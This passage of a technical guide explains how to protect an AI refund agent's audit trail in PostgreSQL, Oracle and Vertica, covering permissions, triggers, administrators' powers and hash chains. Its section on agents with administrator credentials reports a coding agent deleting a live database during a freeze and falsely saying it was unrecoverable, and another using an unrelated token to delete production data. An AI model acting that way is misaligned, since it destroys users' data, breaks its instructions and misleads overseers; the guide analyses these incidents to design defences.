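ALTER TABLE audit.events FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY app_adds ON audit.events FOR INSERT TO refund_app
    WITH CHECK (event_type NOT IN ('approval', 'correction'));
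CREATE POLICY reader_reads ON audit.events FOR SELECT TO audit_reader
    USING (true);
```

`ENABLE` turns the tests on. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains that an operation without a policy then can't touch any rows. `FORCE` also applies the tests to the table's owner, who is normally exempt. The first policy lets the application add any type of row except approvals and corrections, which other roles write. The second lets reviewers read every row, because its test is always true.

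The first policy checks the contents of a row, which a grant can't do because it covers a column whatever its contents. The policy stops an intruder who has the application's password from adding an approval row for the £40 refund. The intruder could still type a manager's name into the `details` of a refund row, so reviewers should accept only approval rows as evidence of approval.

Row-level security is less helpful against changes to old rows. The table has no policy for UPDATE, so an application with a mistaken `GRANT ALL` would get this reply to its attempt on the £40:

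```
UPDATE 0
```

PostgreSQL has run the command successfully on no rows. The £40 is safe, but no error alerts anyone to the attempt, because the row policy left no rows for the command to affect and so the row-level trigger didn't run. Statement-level triggers run even when a command affects no rows, so the shop can restore the error by adding UPDATE and DELETE to the `append_only_table` trigger.

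Row policies can also make a backup incomplete. If the backup program runs under a role that cannot see certain rows, it could omit them without warning. PostgreSQL's `row_security = off` setting makes a query fail with an error if a policy would filter its results, and pg_dump, the standard backup tool, uses that setting by default.

If the shop had time for only one of these controls, it should choose the column-level INSERT grant under a separate owner. The triggers are a second layer that takes little work to add. Row-level security is worth setting up mainly when several roles write different kinds of record to the same table.

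| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open | Who may lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner role that can't log in | Anyone connecting directly as the owner | Members of the owner role and superusers | A superuser, or anyone who may add members to the role |
| INSERT permission alone | Reading, updating, deleting and truncating by the application | False rows, floods of rows and cascading deletions | The table owner or a superuser |
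| Server-set columns | Invented times, row numbers and role names | False values in the other columns | The table owner or a superuser |
| Row-level trigger | Updates and deletions by any role | TRUNCATE and DROP TABLE | The table owner or a superuser |
| TRUNCATE trigger | Emptying the table, by any role | DROP TABLE | The table owner or a superuser |
| Row-level security | Rows of a forbidden type; changes after a mistaken grant | TRUNCATE, cascading deletions and roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute, which skip all policies | The table owner; superusers always bypass it |

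All these controls depend on the PostgreSQL server working correctly. Help Net Security's *PostgreSQL security update fixes 52 vulnerabilities, ends support for PostgreSQL 14* (2026) reports that 32 of the flaws fixed on 12 November scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity, and that some of the fixed bugs could let an attacker execute code. Someone who can run code inside the server process can edit the database's files without any permission on the audit table. Version 14 will get no further fixes, so even a carefully built audit table on a version 14 server will become less secure as people discover new flaws.

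### Common mistakes

The most damaging mistake is to let the application's role own the table. This happens easily because many applications create their tables on first start, which makes them the owners. Revoking UPDATE from the owner doesn't help because, according to the PostgreSQL documentation, owners can always grant their own permissions back. An intruder with the application's password could turn off the triggers and row policies, change a recorded £40 to £4 and turn everything on again, and the table's protections would look as they did before.

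An auditor can check for this with `\dp audit.events`, a command in PostgreSQL's standard terminal program that lists every role's permissions as single letters. INSERT appears as `a`, for "append". If `w` (UPDATE), `d` (DELETE) or `D` (TRUNCATE) appears beside `refund_app`, that role has too many permissions. The auditor should also check who belongs to `audit_owner`, since members of an owning role can inherit its rights. In version 16 and later, an administrator who can create roles but isn't a superuser automatically gets the right to add members to any role they create, so whoever created `audit_owner` may be able to join it.

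A related mistake is to run migrations, the scripts that alter a database's tables when developers release a new version of an application, with the application's own credentials. Frameworks usually do this, so the application ends up owning the tables after all. The effaced guide puts its trigger in a migration, and the matching downgrade script drops it. The guide presents this as an advantage, because anyone who wants to prune old records has to remove the trigger in a script that colleagues can review. That's true only if somebody reviews the script and the running application can't run migrations itself. The shop should give its release system a separate role that can act as `audit_owner`, and keep that role's password off the application's servers.

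The third mistake, which looks like good database design, is to link each audit row to its order with a foreign key, a rule that a value in one table must match a row in another. If the developer adds `ON DELETE CASCADE` to the key, PostgreSQL deletes the audit rows whenever someone deletes the order. This happens even if the application has no DELETE permission on the audit table, because PostgreSQL runs the cascade with the rights of that table's owner. Row policies don't stop it either. *Row security*, the PostgreSQL wiki's design notes for the feature, warns that cascades let users modify rows they shouldn't be able to, and adds that triggers on the target table still run. The shop's triggers would therefore block the cascade, and the order couldn't be deleted. It is simpler to store the order number as a plain value, as `order_no` does, so that the audit row outlives the order.

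A fourth problem arises with large trails, which engineers often divide into partitions, smaller tables that each hold, say, one month of rows. They drop a partition when its month gets too old. *The only scalable delete in Postgres is DROP TABLE* (Pang, 2026) recommends designing tables so that large deletions become `DROP TABLE` or `TRUNCATE`, because deleting millions of individual rows makes extra work for the database. This is good advice for ordinary data, but neither command fires a row-level trigger. A `TRUNCATE` trigger on the main table doesn't protect individual partitions, because it is a statement-level trigger and PostgreSQL copies only row-level triggers to partitions. Each partition therefore needs its own. No ordinary table trigger runs on `DROP TABLE`, so the shop should restrict who can act as the owner of the partition or the schema. A superuser can also create an event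 trigger, which runs on commands that change the database's structure and can block `DROP TABLE` even for the owner.

### The application or the database

Some developers enforce the append-only rule in application code and leave the table itself unprotected. Laravel AI Guardrails, an add-on for web applications built with the Laravel framework, records each attempt to screen a prompt. Laravel applications usually access their tables through Eloquent, a library that represents rows as objects. According to Laravel AI Guardrails' *Append-only audit*, the package makes Eloquent raise an error on any attempt to update, delete or truncate these records.

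The package's documentation gives two reasons for not using a trigger: the same code works with every brand of database, and errors point to the line responsible. Both are advantages for a package whose users run many different databases. A test can also confirm the behaviour without setting up a special database.

The documentation states, "A privileged operator with raw SQL access can still mutate the table," and recommends adding controls in the database. But the risk extends beyond privileged operators. To erase personal data, the package's purge command bypasses the protected Eloquent class and uses Laravel's lower-level query builder. If the command connects under the application's usual role, that role must have permission to change or delete audit rows. Any other code in the application, or an intruder with the role's password, could then change or delete them too.

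*ADR-006* (2026), a design record for the agent platform OpenClaw Enterprise, puts the append-only rule in the database, where two row-level triggers reject updates and deletions from any program. The audit table also sits in a separate PostgreSQL database, partly because restoring the main database from an old backup could otherwise erase every audit row written since. If the shop copied this arrangement, it could no longer save a refund record and its audit row in one ordinary transaction, because such a transaction can't span two databases. *ADR-006* lists consistency between the databases among the things that become harder.

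The design still has gaps. The SQL in the record includes no trigger for TRUNCATE, and the plan is to archive or drop old monthly partitions. The log is also meant to be "tamper-evident", but the measures described in the record only resist tampering, so a change by the table's owner could go unnoticed.

For the refund agent, the database is the better place for the rule because the agent and its application are the most likely sources of a bad change. A check in the application is still useful because developers would see the error while testing.

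### Correcting a wrong row

An honest mistake in an insert-only table stays there, so the shop corrects it by adding a superseding row. Suppose the payment company's statement shows that the third refund of the morning was £25.50, while the trail has £25.00 because the recorder dropped the pence. A member of staff adds this:

```sql
INSERT INTO audit.events
    (event_ref, event_type, order_no, amount, details, supersedes)
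VALUES
    (gen_random_uuid(), 'correction', 5547, 25.50,
     '{"reason": "pence missing", "source": "payment statement"}', 210);
```

The first two lines name the table and the columns to fill. The values then give a new random reference, the type of row, the order, the right amount, the reason with its source, and the number of the row that was wrong. A reviewer afterwards finds both rows:

| Row | Recorded | Written by | Type | Amount | Supersedes |
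|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | Monday 11:40 | `refund_app` | `refund_end` | £25.00 | |
| 388 | Tuesday 09:15 | `audit_corrector` | `correction` | £25.50 | 210 |

The wrong amount is still useful evidence. If a manager approved another refund on Monday afternoon because the day's total looked low, row 210 shows the figure she saw.

Reports need the corrected total, which a view can supply. A view is a saved query that people can read like a table.

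```sql
CREATE VIEW audit.current_events WITH (security_invoker = true) AS
SELECT * FROM audit.events AS e
WHERE NOT EXISTS
    (SELECT FROM audit.events AS c WHERE c.supersedes = e.event_id);
GRANT SELECT ON audit.current_events TO audit_reader;
```

The query returns every row that no other row supersedes, and the last line lets reviewers use the view. The `security_invoker` setting applies the reader's permissions and policies. Without it, PostgreSQL would apply the owner's, and the view would appear empty, because `FORCE` subjects the owner to policies and none of them lets the owner read. The `UNIQUE` constraint on `supersedes` lets only one row replace row 210. If that correction, row 388, is also wrong, the next one has to supersede row 388, so the corrections form a single chain.

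Anyone who can write a superseding row can change what these reports show. An intruder could leave the £40 row alone and add a "correction" to £4, making the view show £4 without breaking the append-only rule. So `refund_app` isn't allowed to fill in `supersedes`. The shop creates a fourth role, `audit_corrector`, with INSERT on the columns in the example and a row policy that accepts only corrections. Staff use this role from a program that the agent can't reach. A reviewer investigating a dispute should read the full table, because the view is only a convenience for totals.

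### False rows and floods

An intruder who controls the application can falsify the trail with only INSERT permission. It can record a refund of £4 while sending the payment company a refund request for £40, so it doesn't need to alter the row afterwards. The database cannot compare the two amounts. PostgreSQL's *Constraints* (2026) explains that a check constraint tests whether a value satisfies a stated condition, such as a price above zero. The condition on `amount` rejects a refund of minus £40 but accepts the false entry of £4.

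The shop's refund limit belongs in the refund tool, and the audit table should accept records of refunds that exceed it. If a developer added `CHECK (amount <= 30)` to the audit table, the table would reject the record of any refund over £30, including one that had already gone through, and those are the refunds an investigator most wants to find.

The intruder could also hide the £40 refund among fake ones. PostgreSQL can generate rows from a counter, so one short INSERT command could add a million plausible refunds, each with its own random reference. PostgreSQL has no built-in limit on how many rows a role may add. A check constraint can cap the size of the `details` field, but it tests one row at a time, so it can't limit the number of rows. If the fake rows fill the disk, they may also stop the shop from issuing refunds.

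The shop can reduce the damage by keeping the trail on a separate disk and by alerting someone when rows arrive much faster than usual. If the flood happens, the false rows will probably stay in the table, because nobody can delete them without lifting the controls. The server-set columns show the role `refund_app` and the real arrival time for every false row, so a reviewer can isolate the minutes in which a million refunds appeared and compare those rows with the payment company's statement.

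## Privileged administrators: what they can override and what built-in immutable tables change

Some administrator can lift every control on the shop's audit table, because PostgreSQL stores permissions in its own editable tables, the system catalogues. When `refund_app` tries to change £40 to £4, the server looks up that role's permissions, finds no right to update `audit.events` and refuses. Someone has to be able to edit those permissions so that the shop can add a new reviewer or undo a mistaken grant, and that person can also grant themselves the right to update `audit.events`.

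A rule forbidding the shop's database administrator to grant himself UPDATE wouldn't help, because the database would have to store it as another setting, and the administrator manages the settings. To restrict him, the shop has to put the rule somewhere he can't edit it, either in the code of the database program or on a computer he doesn't control.

### The ladder of power

The refund application has the fewest privileges. The grants, triggers and row policies all restrict it, so an intruder with its password can add false rows but can't change or delete existing ones.

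The table owner can lift all of those controls, but a superuser can still restrict the owner with an event trigger that blocks `DROP TABLE` and any `ALTER TABLE` command that would weaken the table's protection. If the superuser has turned on statement logging, the owner can't turn it off, so the owner's commands appear in the server log.

No control inside PostgreSQL holds against a superuser, who can remove the event trigger and change the logging settings. A superuser can also run programs on the server as the operating-system account that runs PostgreSQL and owns the database's files. Log entries already sent to another machine are safe if the superuser has no access to that machine. Hosted PostgreSQL providers generally keep the superuser role for themselves and give customers a weaker administrative role. Using a hosted service is therefore an easy and worthwhile way to avoid having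 superusers on staff, though the provider still has some.

The host administrator can edit the database files directly without a database role, a limit that Microsoft acknowledges for its ledger. Encrypting the files helps a little. According to *Managing Tables*, a chapter of Oracle's database manual, encryption prevents people from reading sensitive data by opening the files with operating-system tools. But it doesn't stop anyone from deleting the files or replacing them with an older copy, and because the running database needs the key, a person who controls the machine can often get it too. The host administrator also sets the machine's clock, which supplies the times in the shop's `recorded_at` column, so those times are only as trustworthy as the administrator.

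Whoever controls the backups and the cloud account has the most power. This person can delete the whole disk or replace the database with last month's copy, which lacks this month's rows. Some cloud services let customers lock their backups against this. The AWS tutorial *Enable Amazon RDS for Oracle immutable tables for protected workloads* describes two lock modes. In governance mode, users with sufficient permissions in the cloud account can remove the lock. In compliance mode, nobody can remove it after a grace period, and the customer has to pay for the storage until the backups expire.

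A compliance-mode lock is the only one of these controls that the shop's most powerful administrator cannot override, but it protects the backup copies, not the live database. Someone could still alter the live audit table, and the shop would find out only by comparing it with a locked copy.

### Oracle's immutable tables

Oracle puts the append-only rule in the database engine. An ordinary table has an owner who may do anything to it, but when someone creates an immutable table, the engine itself refuses to change the rows, and no permission exists that would make it agree. A version of the shop's table might look like this:

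```sql
CREATE IMMUTABLE TABLE audit_events (
    event_ref   VARCHAR2(36),
    event_type  VARCHAR2(30),
    order_no    NUMBER,
    amount      NUMBER(10,2),
    details     VARCHAR2(4000)
)
NO DROP UNTIL 90 DAYS IDLE
NO DELETE UNTIL 365 DAYS AFTER INSERT;
```

The columns resemble those of the PostgreSQL table (`VARCHAR2` is Oracle's text type). None are listed for the time or the writer's identity because Oracle records each row's creation time and a user number in hidden columns. The last two lines are required. `NO DROP` protects the table, and `NO DELETE` protects its rows.

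| Clause | Effect | Shortest period | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `NO DROP` | Nobody can drop the table while it contains any rows | No period to set | No reduction |
| `NO DROP UNTIL n DAYS IDLE` | Nobody can drop the table until its newest row is n days old | 0 days, though Oracle recommends at least 16 | Increase only |
| `NO DELETE` | Nobody can delete any row | No period to set | None if the creator adds `LOCKED` |
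| `NO DELETE UNTIL n DAYS AFTER INSERT` | Nobody can delete a row until it is n days old | 16 days | Increase only, or none if the creator adds `LOCKED` |

`LOCKED` freezes the row retention period at its original value, so nobody can even extend it. An organization that isn't sure how long it needs its records should probably omit `LOCKED` and start with a shorter period, because it can lengthen the period later but can't shorten it.

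In the AWS tutorial, the table's owner inserts five rows, then tries to delete one row, update the same row and drop the table. Oracle rejects all three attempts with an error. In the shop's case, changing £40 to £4 would also fail for the application, the owner and the database administrator. Oracle's most powerful built-in account, SYS, can delete rows, but only expired ones. Oracle's *DBMS_IMMUTABLE_TABLE*, the manual page for the deletion procedure, states that if a user requests a cut-off date inside the protected period, the database uses the latest date the retention setting allows instead.

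The engine also blocks several operations that caused trouble in PostgreSQL. Nobody can truncate an immutable table, drop one of its partitions or turn it back into an ordinary table, and Oracle doesn't accept `ON DELETE CASCADE` on it. A developer who tries one of these by mistake gets an error instead of losing audit records.

The two retention periods run separately, so a table's owner may be able to drop it while its rows are still under protection. Suppose the shop retires its refund agent on 1 March and the last row dates from that day. By 30 May the table has been idle for 90 days and its owner may drop it, although that row has 275 days of protection left. Oracle's own example also allows this, since it protects rows for 100 days but lets the owner drop the table after 40 idle days. The AWS tutorial advises starting with the minimum periods and adjusting them later. That is reasonable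 for an experiment, but with an idle period of 0 days the owner can drop the table at any time, whatever the row period. For an audit trail, the idle period should be at least as long as the row period.

An administrator can also weaken new tables in advance through a system setting. Oracle's *BLOCKCHAIN_TABLE_MAX_NO_DROP* explains that when the setting is 0, users who specify an idle period must choose 0 days. An auditor should therefore check both periods in the database's list of immutable tables rather than rely on the word "immutable" in the table's definition.

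An intruder who can create a table that nobody may drop for ten years can fill the disk with rows that nobody can remove. Oracle's *Blockchain*, a list of new features, gives this attack as the reason for a new privilege called TABLE RETENTION, which a user needs in order to set an idle period above a certain threshold. Oracle's *BLOCKCHAIN_TABLE_RETENTION_THRESHOLD* puts the default threshold at 16 days and the maximum at 365,000 days, or about a thousand years. The threshold setting has existed since version 23ai of the database. On a server with default settings, the shop's developer would need the privilege to create the table above, because its idle period is 90 days.

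Newer versions also let users drop a column from an immutable table. Oracle then hides the column but keeps its data. If somebody dropped `amount`, the £40 would still be on disk, but a reviewer running an ordinary query wouldn't see it. She could find out that a column had been dropped from Oracle's record of which columns were valid over time.

### Vertica's immutable rows

Vertica, a database for analysing very large tables, takes a simpler approach. An administrator applies one setting, `SET IMMUTABLE ROWS`, to an existing table, and nobody can reverse it. Vertica's *Immutable tables* describes the result as an insert-only table whose existing data nobody can modify, "regardless of user privileges". The table has no retention period after which somebody may delete individual rows.

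The setting forbids UPDATE and DELETE, along with some functions that manage partitions. Nobody can rename a column, either. If the shop's table had columns for the amount requested and the amount paid, swapping their names would make every row misleading without changing any values. The setting also prevents anyone from adding a column with Vertica's SET USING option, which fills the column by querying other tables.

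Users can still transfer the table to a new owner or move it to another schema. Vertica also permits "block operations on multiple table rows, or the entire table". The guarantee therefore covers edits to individual rows but may not protect the table as a whole, so an organization still needs to restrict who owns it.

The setting applies immediately to rows already in the table, including any that somebody altered beforehand. Vertica records when the table became immutable, both as a clock time and as an epoch, an internal marker of the database's progress through its changes. An auditor can compare that time with the dates of the records. If a table supposedly holds refunds since March but became immutable in June, the setting cannot show whether anyone changed rows during the first three months. The same question arises in Oracle, which now lets users convert an ordinary table into an immutable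 one.

One of Vertica's arguments for this design is that checksums on rows and blocks are slow and "not foolproof" against administrators. That is a fair criticism of checksums stored in the same database, where an administrator might recompute them, but it doesn't apply to a hash that the shop's accountant received by email.

### Where engine-enforced immutability stops

An administrator can't override the engine's immutability rule through the database, but can bypass it by editing the underlying files. Oracle's immutable tables contain no hashes linking their rows, so they can't be used to detect such edits. Oracle markets this kind of detection as an advantage of its separate blockchain tables.

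An administrator can also get around the rule by restoring a backup, as Oracle openly acknowledges. Rewinding the whole database to Monday morning erases every change made since then, including new rows in immutable tables. Oracle deliberately allows this because a company may need to rewind its database to repair corrupted data. The shop might still notice, since its orders and customer accounts would also go back to Monday, and the payment company's statement would list refunds missing from the database.

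Retention periods depend on the system clock, so setting the clock forward could let someone delete a row before its 365-day retention period has passed. Oracle therefore warns customers to restrict who can change the time and to review any changes.

| Who wants to change a row | Insert-only table in PostgreSQL | Immutable table in Oracle or Vertica |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Refused | Refused |
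| Table owner | Possible after removing the controls | Refused; Oracle allows deletion after the row period |
| Superuser or database administrator | Possible | Refused, with the same exception |
| Host administrator | Possible by changing the files | Possible by changing the files |
| Controller of backups and cloud account | Possible by restoring or deleting the database | Possible by restoring or deleting the database |

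Built-in immutability blocks the actions in the second and third rows of the table. These matter because far more people know how to run an UPDATE command than how to edit a database file without corrupting it, and an administrator's mistake is a more common danger than deliberate forgery. PostgreSQL has no equivalent feature, so an organization that uses it would have to move to another database for this protection. I doubt that a small organization should, because a copy of the trail held by someone else would cost less and also help against the actions in the last two rows.

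### An agent with administrator credentials

A database checks the credential sent with a command. It cannot check whether a person, a script or an AI agent sent the command, or what the sender was supposed to be doing. An agent therefore belongs on the ladder at the level of the strongest credential it can reach, even if nobody meant it to use that credential. Two well-documented deletions show how high that level can be.

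In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. On the ninth day he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database. According to Tom's Hardware, this happened during a "code and action freeze". The agent had been instructed to change nothing, but it still had the access it needed to delete the database.

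The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually, but in a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that Replit's rollback function had worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, improvements to rollback and a "planning-only" mode. The separation is the most important change because it takes the credential away from the agent.

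If Lemkin had kept an audit table in that database, permissions and triggers would have given it little protection, because an agent that can delete the whole database has at least an owner's powers. According to a description quoted in The Stack, the rollback function reverts edits by the user and the AI, as well as "any database changes and AI conversation context". Rolling back to a point before the deletion would therefore restore the older audit rows but remove any row about the deletion itself, along with the conversation that led to it. It would be safer to export the audit trail and the conversation before rolling back.

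The second deletion took place on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs the bookings of car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is a first-hand account by its founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which a database keeps its files. It searched for a way to do this and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The agent used it to delete the production database in nine seconds, with a single request to the hosting company, Railway.

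Railway's account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches Crane's on the main events. Both men write that the token had far more power than its job required, but Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token's permissions, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but the website didn't make that option obvious. Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but its API carried out the request immediately.

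No control on an audit table would have made any difference here, because the agent never logged in to the database. It acted at the highest level of access, through the hosting company Railway, where deleting the disk would have destroyed an Oracle immutable table as quickly as an ordinary one. The audit table would also have had no record of the deletion, since a database can't log a command sent to its host. Railway evidently knew which request had arrived and what kind of token came with it. But a token identifies only the credential used, and Railway's interface treated the request exactly as it would have treated one from a developer's script. To connect the request with the agent's task, an investigator would need a record from the agent's side, stored somewhere else.

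In *The AI Act went live two months ago*, the blogger slabb (2026) complains that the most complete account of the deletion came from the agent, in a transcript that nobody outside the company could verify. When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation may be true, but the model produced it afterwards, on request.

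Crane at first believed the backups were gone too, because Railway stored them on the same volume, so he restored a three-month-old copy. An audit table in that copy would have lacked three months of rows. He spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, which other companies had kept. Railway later recovered the data from separate off-site backups. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both sides confirmed the recovery. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the dashboard. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API and to backup deletion.

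Delaying deletions is particularly useful when agents can request them. A human administrator may hesitate before running a destructive command, or a colleague may notice and step in. Abdelwahab notes that agents move faster, take more steps and often keep going after a mistake. A two-day delay before a deletion takes effect gives someone time to object, however quickly the request was sent. Crane also wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. He notes that Cursor's agent already had instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked, and concludes that prompt instructions are only advisory.

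### The Post Office and Horizon

The Replit and PocketOS deletions were obvious within hours. Privileged access can do more damage when nobody knows it exists, as it did in a long dispute over an ordinary accounting system at Britain's Post Office.

The Post Office introduced the system, Horizon, in its branches in 2000. The computer company Fujitsu ran it. Subpostmasters, who managed local branches under contract, entered each sale and payment, and every four or five weeks Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office generally held the subpostmaster responsible for the difference. Courts convicted hundreds of subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

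A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, arguing that Horizon was unreliable and had caused shortfalls that weren't real. *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Mr Justice Fraser, 2019) records the Post Office's answer that the system was robust and that carelessness, fault or criminality by the claimants could explain the discrepancies. This argument works only if the accounts couldn't have changed in some other way, whether through a software fault or through somebody with behind-the-scenes access.

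The two sides agreed on a list of questions for the court, several of which could be asked about any audit trail. Could the Post Office or Fujitsu access a branch's records remotely? Could they insert, edit or delete transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent? Did permission controls limit that ability, did the system log its use, and how often did anyone use it?

The court found that Fujitsu could insert, edit and delete branch data without the subpostmaster knowing, and that Horizon had bugs, errors and defects that could cause false shortfalls. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), who were the claimants' barristers, report in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that the court ruled in favour of the subpostmasters. Their commentary is not neutral, but the outcome is undisputed.

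Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts, so the Post Office couldn't show by elimination that a subpostmaster had caused a shortfall. That access doesn't prove that staff changed any particular branch's accounts or invented the shortfalls, and software faults were at the centre of the case. A subpostmaster who said "I didn't do this" in 2005 had no way to find out who else could write to the record, which the Post Office treated as reliable.

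The shop would be in the Post Office's position if it blamed an employee for the £40 refund because the audit table contained his approval. Before relying on that row, it should be able to name everyone who could have written or altered it, including staff at the hosting company and any agent with their credentials. It should also be able to afford to check the audit data. A side issue in the Horizon case was whether Fujitsu's charges for audit data requests had discouraged the Post Office from making them.

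### Separation of duties

Organisations usually deal with powerful administrators by dividing their powers among several people, a practice called separation of duties. Oracle's TABLE RETENTION privilege is a small example. According to Oracle's *Database Error Messages*, a user who requests too long an idle period should choose a shorter one or ask "the security administrator" to grant the privilege. If the user and the security administrator are different people, the user can't make a table undroppable for ten years without the administrator's agreement.

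Dividing powers evenly isn't enough for an audit trail, because a host administrator can edit the files without anyone's help. The division that matters is between changing the records and changing the evidence that people use to check them. For the shop it could look like this:

| Person | Holds | Must not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Right to release the refund application | Owner's role, cloud account, stored copies |
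| Database administrator | Owner's role and database settings | Cloud account, stored copies |
| Shop's manager | Cloud account and backups | Database passwords, stored copies |
| Outside accountant | Copies of the trail, which she compares with the live table | Any right to write to the database |

The agent has only the application's credentials, and no machine it runs on should contain a token from the other rows. PocketOS would have failed this test because of a single file. Dividing roles among several agents doesn't provide the same protection as dividing them among several people, because agents that run on the same model and read the same misleading document may all make the same mistake.

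A shop with two employees can't assign the table's four roles to four different people. It should combine the first three and give the last to the accountant, because her copy is the only item in the table that people in the other roles can't alter.

Separation of duties assumes that the people involved won't cooperate in wrongdoing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two administrators has a 1 in 20 chance of agreeing to falsify a record. If they decide independently, the chance that both agree is 1 in 400. But if there is also a 1 in 50 chance that their manager orders them to do it and both obey, the risk is at least 1 in 50, which is eight times as high. Adding a third administrator who would also obey that manager wouldn't bring the risk below 1 in 50.

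People can also fail to check one another without colluding. The Post Office and its contractor Fujitsu were separate organisations, but neither had much to gain from discovering that Horizon's figures were wrong. A useful checker needs a reason to object as well as independence. The shop's hosting company is independent of the shop, but it doesn't care whether a row contains £40 or £4. The payment company does, because it sent the money and has to balance its own books.

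## Hash chains and Merkle trees: making alterations detectable

The hash the shop emails its accountant at noon lets her check the trail without keeping a copy of every row. It is the same length whether it covers one refund or a whole database, and anyone with the data can compute it quickly. With a good cryptographic hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the data or find two different pieces of data with the same hash.

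A hash chain feeds each record's hash into the next one. If H is the hash function and h(i) is the hash for record i, the rule is:

```
h(i) = H( h(i-1), record i )
```

The third refund's hash depends on the third refund and the second hash, which depends on the second refund and the first hash. The latest hash therefore depends on the whole history.

### The three refunds worked by hand

A toy function shows how a hash chain works: h(i) = (7 × h(i-1) + amount) mod 101, where "mod 101" means the remainder after dividing by 101. The chain starts from 0.

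| Refund | Original working | Hash | Working with £4 in place of £40 | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, £12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| Second, £40 | 7 × 12 + 40 = 124 | 23 | 7 × 12 + 4 = 88 | 88 |
| Third, £25 | 7 × 23 + 25 = 186 | 85 | 7 × 88 + 25 = 641 | 35 |

If the accountant wrote down 85 at noon and the rows now give 35, she knows somebody has changed them. She'd also notice if somebody deleted the £40 refund, which would give 8, or swapped the second and third refunds, which would give 96.

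The shop can also store each hash beside its row. If somebody changes the £40 but not the stored hashes, a reviewer who recomputes the chain gets 88 for a row marked 23. She then knows that the mismatch starts at the second record.

The toy function is useless for security because a forger can easily find other refunds that fit. For example, refunds of £14, £26 and £25, all under the £30 limit, give the hashes 14, 23 and 85. The last hash is the same as before. Even a forger who changed amounts at random would get 85 about once every 101 attempts.

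SHA-256, a widely used standard, produces 256 bits, so it has about 10^77 possible outputs. It mixes the input so thoroughly that nobody has found a practical way to steer the result. A forger who wants a false row with the same hash as an existing one can only guess. Finding any two inputs that share a hash is easier, and might help a developer prepare a £40 record and a £4 record with the same hash in advance. But this would still take about 2^128 attempts, or roughly ten billion billion years at a trillion attempts a second.

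A real chain also hashes the entire row, so changing the time, order number or instruction version would alter the hash, just as changing the amount does.

### What a chain misses

The chain cannot reveal a change to its last record, because no later record stores that record's hash. If an intruder changes the £25 refund to £5, the record's hash changes from 85 to 65, and he can overwrite the stored hash to match. He can also delete the record, which leaves a valid chain of two records with hashes 12 and 23.

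Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, call the removal of the latest records a truncation attack. They consider it realistic because intruders often want first to delete the entries from just before the break-in. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a plain hash chain missed an edit or deletion only when it affected the final event.

A superuser can change the £40 to £4 and also replace the stored hashes 23 and 85 with 88 and 35, so that every row agrees with its neighbours. Even SHA-256 wouldn't prevent this, because it is public and uses no secret. The prototype built by Bindschaedler and colleagues typically needed 48 microseconds to record and chain an event, and at that speed she could rechain a million rows in less than a minute.

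A chain kept only in the audit database therefore exposes edits by someone who is in a hurry or doesn't know about the hashes, but a careful administrator can avoid detection by recomputing them. To detect that, the shop still needs the accountant's copy of the hash, a short value that covers every row up to noon.

### Turning a row into bytes

A hash function works on bytes, so the recorder has to convert each row into bytes first. This conversion, called serialisation, must be canonical, meaning that the same row always produces the same bytes. These two pieces of JSON, a common text format for data, describe the same refund:

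```
{"order": 5531, "amount": 40.00}
{"amount": 40, "order": 5531}
```

Their hashes differ completely. If the recorder hashes the first and a reviewer's program hashes the second, the check fails even though nobody has altered anything. This can easily happen in the shop's PostgreSQL table. The `details` column is `jsonb`, which doesn't preserve key order, and `recorded_at` appears differently to reviewers whose sessions use different time zones. After a few false alarms, staff may start to ignore failed checks, even when a record has been altered.

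A worse mistake is to encode two different records identically. If the recorder joins the order number to the amount with nothing between them, a £40 refund on order 5531 and a £140 refund on order 553 both become `553140`. A forger could then swap one for the other without changing the hash, even if the hash function is strong. The recorder can prevent this by including the length or type of each value in the data it hashes.

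The Flight Recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues uses deterministic CBOR, a binary format with fixed rules for ordering keys and encoding numbers. They chose it because JSON allows differences in key order, decimal numbers and accented letters. Their structured CBOR events took about 6 microseconds each to record, compared with 20 for plain JSON, but needed 75% more storage. The events also differed in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format, though it does suggest that a canonical format needn't be slow.

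### Putting simultaneous records in order

Each record in a chain needs a predecessor that no other record shares. Suppose two copies of the refund application finish a refund at the same moment. Both read the latest hash, 85, and both write a row that follows it. The chain now has two branches, and a reviewer can't tell whether the split was an accident or an attempt to keep two versions of history.

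The usual remedy is to write events one at a time. The Flight Recorder sends all events through a single writer, which gives each one the next number. Events that ran at the same time can also share a tag, so that an investigator doesn't treat their order as meaningful. The numbers show the order in which the recorder handled events, which may differ from the order in which they happened.

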